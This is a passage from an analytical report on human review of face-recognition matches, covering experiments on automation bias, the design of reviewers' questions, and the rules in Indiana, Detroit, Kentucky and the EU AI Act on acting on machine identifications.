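Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 343 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no evidence about whether the faces matched.

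Without a label, volunteers wrongly judged 19% of the pairs that showed different people to be the same person. The rate was 25% when the label said "same person" and 17% when it said "different people". The labels shifted the volunteers' decision criterion but left $d'$ about the same. They had the same effect whether volunteers thought a computer or a person had written them, although more volunteers had said they distrusted identifications by other people than by computers.

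Such a reviewer can add little certainty. Suppose a machine's match has a 90% chance of being right. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones, so agreement from one of them would raise the probability to 97%. Agreement from someone who had seen the label "same person" would raise it to 96%. Neither reaches a 99% threshold, and both figures would be lower if people and machines found the same pairs difficult.

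People who judge first can still be swayed by a program's answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated program, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the 92.3% they would have scored by always copying the program.

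The program's advice led people to correct 1,513 wrong answers and abandon 138 right ones. They were most easily swayed when unsure. When the program was wrong, they gave up their answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing, compared with 7% if they had said "definitely". They didn't accept significantly more of the program's errors under time pressure, but it made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

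These people were better off following the machine if the goal was to raise average accuracy. For catching the machine's rare mistakes, the useful evidence is the answer they gave before seeing the machine's. An agent could stop whenever that answer disagreed with its own, but with reviewers like these it would stop far too often, because they were wrong about a third of the time. The method therefore needs reviewers who are good at the task. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining independent judgments from examiners and algorithms improved accuracy.

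### Designing the question

A score or a criminal record can sway a reviewer as well. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the score of 98 as looking most like the robber, but were no more likely to pick him. In a second task, one randomly chosen candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, and he received 51% of the picks, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The first task used white faces and the second black faces, so the difference in results may not be due to the kind of information.

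Professionals can be biased too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment that gave fingerprint examiners computer search results in a shuffled order. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that a supposed expert's verdict also swayed later reviewers, and that those who were good with faces were no less susceptible.

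Stewart and Kukucka propose hiding scores and personal details until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, shuffling the candidates, and documenting any later change of mind. They would then have a second reviewer check the result without knowing the first one's answer. They also suggest adding fillers, such as people who died before the crime. Their experiment shows the need for such measures but doesn't test them.

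An agent could follow the same principles when it asks for help. A care robot that asks a nurse "Is this Maria Keller?" reveals its own answer. It could instead ask "Who is this?" and hand over the tablets only if the nurse's answer matches its own. If it has a shortlist, it could show the names in random order, without percentages, and include "none of these". Nobody appears to have tested such questions with robots, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments with faces.

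It also matters whom the robot asks. Howard and colleagues note that people are excellent at recognising faces they know, but make errors more than 10% of the time when matching unfamiliar ones. A nurse who sees Maria every day is therefore a much better check than a remote operator comparing her with a photograph.

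## What do laws and courts require before anyone acts on a machine's identification?

American rules on face matches mostly require police to have some other evidence, while a European Union rule will require two people to check the match. None of these rules sets a minimum confidence level for the machine, and they cover little besides faces. Argueta and colleagues note that no US federal law covers lineups that follow a face search, so a suspect's protection depends on where the police are investigating.

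| Rule | What it demands | Error it could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana statute | Other evidence before a lineup | A witness picks a lookalike supplied by the search | In force since July 2025 |
| Detroit settlement | Independent evidence before a lineup, and more than a match and a lineup before an arrest | Police treat the witness's choice as confirmation of the match | Binds Detroit only |
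| Kentucky ruling | Corroboration before an arrest | Police arrest someone on a match alone | Early ruling in one lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate confirmation by two people | Someone acts on a match that nobody has checked properly | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

### Indiana's rule on lineups

Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who identify a suspect with face recognition may not hold a lineup without "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology" to support their suspicion. (Argueta and colleagues date the law to 2026, but the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives 1 July 2025.) The lineup in the Dillon case would now be illegal in Indiana if, as the ACLU says, the police had only the match when they showed Dillon's photograph to the restaurant manager.

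The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) originally required "a basis, independent of" face recognition, but a committee replaced those words with the present ones in February 2025. An officer who compares the suspect's photograph with the video by eye might call that comparison other evidence, even though it mostly repeats the software's judgment. The original, stricter wording would make this harder to argue, and the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 875* (2026), a filed bill, uses it.

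The law also sets no standard for how strong the other evidence must be. Suppose a man found by a search has a 10% chance of being the culprit, and police then learn that he drives the same common model of car as the culprit. If a guilty suspect is twice as likely as an innocent one to drive that model, the probability rises to 18%. If a witness then picks him from a lineup, it rises to only 38%, based on the results for the largest gallery in Argueta and colleagues' experiment. Evidence that is ten times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one would raise the probability to 53% before the lineup and 75% after the witness picks him.

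The committee also weakened the rule on confidence. The first draft called for a clear statement in the witness's own words, but the Indiana Code now requires officers to document "any statement" about confidence, so an officer who never asks may have nothing to record. The committee's version still required that the person running the lineup not know who the suspect was. The enacted definition does not (Indiana Code, *Lineup investigator*, 2025). Sanford criticises this omission in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* (2025) on behalf of the Innocence Project, which had campaigned for the law.

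If police break the rules, another section of the Indiana Code (2025) lets a defendant use that to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. This helps at trial, but Dillon's case never reached one, and he had already been to jail when prosecutors dropped the charges. Officers may not know about the face recognition rule. The State of Indiana's *2025 Legal Update* (2025), a summary of new laws for police, lists the lineup procedures but omits the face recognition rule.

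The statute restricts lineups, not arrests. A detective with only a face match could skip the lineup and apply for an arrest warrant.

### The Kentucky ruling on arrests

Alain Vizcay Osorio says this is roughly what happened to him. Police arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

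On 6 November 2026, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. This second point concerns a different error, in which a judge signs a warrant without realising how little evidence supports it. Dillon's lawyers similarly complain about facts left out of the warrant application in his case.

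The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he relied on the match alone or whether he owes Osorio any money. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer may be able to raise that defence again once both sides have presented evidence. Other judges don't have to follow the decision.

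The reported ruling also doesn't specify what would count as corroboration. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the victim had picked her from a lineup after the face search. Judge Levy called her arrest and jailing "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit against the officer, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The two decisions don't contradict each other, since Levy ruled later in the process and on different facts. But together they could lead a detective to think a match is safe to act on once a witness agrees with it. The witness's agreement adds little if the search supplied a close lookalike.

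### What Detroit agreed to

The ACLU, which represented Robert Williams, announced the terms of the settlement he reached with Detroit in June 2024. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or solely on a match and a lineup that directly follows it. Before they hold such a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.

These terms would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest the year before, because the police had no independent evidence against her. Insurance Journal reports that her case was one of two that led Detroit to change its practice.

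The city also paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to train its officers and audit the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, but the agreement doesn't bind any other police force.

### Two people under Article 14(5)

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "remote biometric identification", which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their taking part, by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

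This would stop a guard from acting on a raw alert and make one careless reviewer less dangerous. If two reviewers each wrongly accepted 19% of false matches, as volunteers who saw no label did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, and made their mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4%. But they would be looking at the same two faces, so the real figure would be higher. In Detroit, three people approved the false match to Woodruff.

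The word "separately" suggests that each reviewer should reach their own judgment, but the Act doesn't explicitly bar the second from seeing the first one's answer. Under one of its introductory recitals, the person operating the system can be one of the two reviewers, and automatic logs of both checks may be enough, so that the rule doesn't cause needless delay.

The requirement has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police but not a football stadium. Article 26(10) would still forbid exempt police to make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

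Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields with the new date.

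Even then, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the new requirements will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes substantially. The Act doesn't define "substantially". However, the version passed in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### Compared with the advice on eyewitnesses

The psychologists' 2020 recommendations call for evidence against any suspect before a lineup. Detroit's terms come closest to this for suspects found by a face search. Indiana's law has the same purpose but accepts weaker evidence. It also applies only to suspects found by face recognition, so a detective there can still put other suspects in a lineup on a hunch. The Florida bill would prevent this in Florida by requiring an "evidence-based reason" for every suspect.

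The Kentucky ruling applies later, when a detective seeks an arrest. By then, a lineup may already have altered the witness's memory. The European rule is further from the recommendation, because it requires more people to check the match but no new evidence. The rule would not have helped Angela Lipps if two reviewers had correctly confirmed that she was the woman pictured on the fake identity card.

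### What the rules leave out

None of these rules clearly covers a gun detector like the one in Baltimore County. Indiana's bill defined face recognition as software that analyses facial features, and Article 14(5) concerns identifying people, not objects. Meredith referred to AI in general, but he was writing about arrests. American police can briefly stop and search someone on weaker grounds than they need for an arrest, and the ruling doesn't settle whether a camera alert is enough to justify that.

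The American rules mostly don't cover private robots either. The Constitution's limits on searches and arrests apply to governments, and the Indiana and Detroit rules apply to police. A security company's robot could turn someone away because of a mistaken match without breaking any of these rules, although the person might be able to sue the company for negligence.

In Europe, the Act's duties for users of AI don't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The owner of a household robot would therefore normally be exempt, but a care home would not. If a care home's robot compares a resident with a single record, it is verifying an identity and falls outside Article 14(5). If it searches the records of everyone in the building, it might count as remote biometric identification, and two members of staff might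 have to confirm every delivery. The drafters probably didn't have medicine deliveries in mind, so a court or regulator may have to decide whether such a search counts.

None of the four rules applies to a software agent that pays the wrong supplier or changes the wrong customer's record, because the agent isn't using faces.

There is also little duty to report how often identifications are wrong. A model policy for police from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, measured in NIST's tests, but leaves the percentage blank. A police force that filled it in would still not know how often its own matches were right. But the policy does require forces to keep records of their searches, and they could work this out from those records if they also recorded how each case turned out.

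The EU Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it does not specifically require them to test whether confidence scores are calibrated. Detroit's audit could produce useful numbers for one city. However, it covers only cases that led to a warrant, so it would miss false matches that officers discarded.

### Looser rules or a ban?

Supporters of face recognition argue that a lead does little harm if officers investigate it properly. The Kentucky League of Cities writes in its policy that the technology "increases public safety" and that a match can generate leads but doesn't by itself justify an arrest. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell such systems, has opposed outright bans and favours keeping a person in charge of decisions.

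Police also point to the harm that delay can cause. In 2018 a man killed five people at the offices of the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland and then refused to give his name. Police identified him with a face search, and the county's police chief said that identifying him would have taken much longer without it. This was a good use of the technology, but an unusually safe one, because officers already had the gunman in custody and could take a clear photograph of him. They needed the search only to find his name, not to determine who had committed the crime.

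Requiring other evidence first would lose some correct identifications, because some crimes leave little evidence besides a video. Suppose a face search produces 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and witnesses pick suspects at the same rates as they did with Argueta and colleagues' largest gallery. Without the requirement, witnesses would pick about 27 guilty suspects and 10 innocent ones. Now suppose police can find other evidence against 80% of the guilty suspects and 10% of the innocent ones (these two rates are invented). With the requirement, witnesses would pick about 22 guilty suspects and one innocent one, which means about five fewer correct identifications and nine fewer false ones.

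Some civil liberties lawyers want police to stop using facial recognition altogether. In the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*, Sidney Thaxter of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argues that it "has no place in the justice system" and accuses police of concealing their use of it. The ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) calls the technology "fundamentally unreliable" and describes a search followed by a lineup as "a recipe for misidentifications".

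The strongest evidence for a ban is that written limits have failed. Jacksonville Beach already had a rule that matches were only leads, and Osorio's complaint describes a similar policy in Florence. A ban would be easier to enforce than a rule about how much weight a detective may give a match. It would also address the objection that even a perfectly accurate system would let governments track people who have done nothing wrong.

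But a ban would also give up the correct leads, and nobody has counted them. The ACLU's own suit for Dillon asks for damages and for policy changes to prevent more wrongful arrests. A stricter evidence rule could be such a change.

Legislators have other options between these positions. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses state laws that require probable cause or limit searches to serious crimes, and argues for special warrants for face recognition. Fewer searches would mean fewer false matches, and a judge could refuse a search that police wanted for a trivial reason. But a warrant wouldn't make any particular match more reliable, so police would still need other evidence before showing the suspect to a witness.
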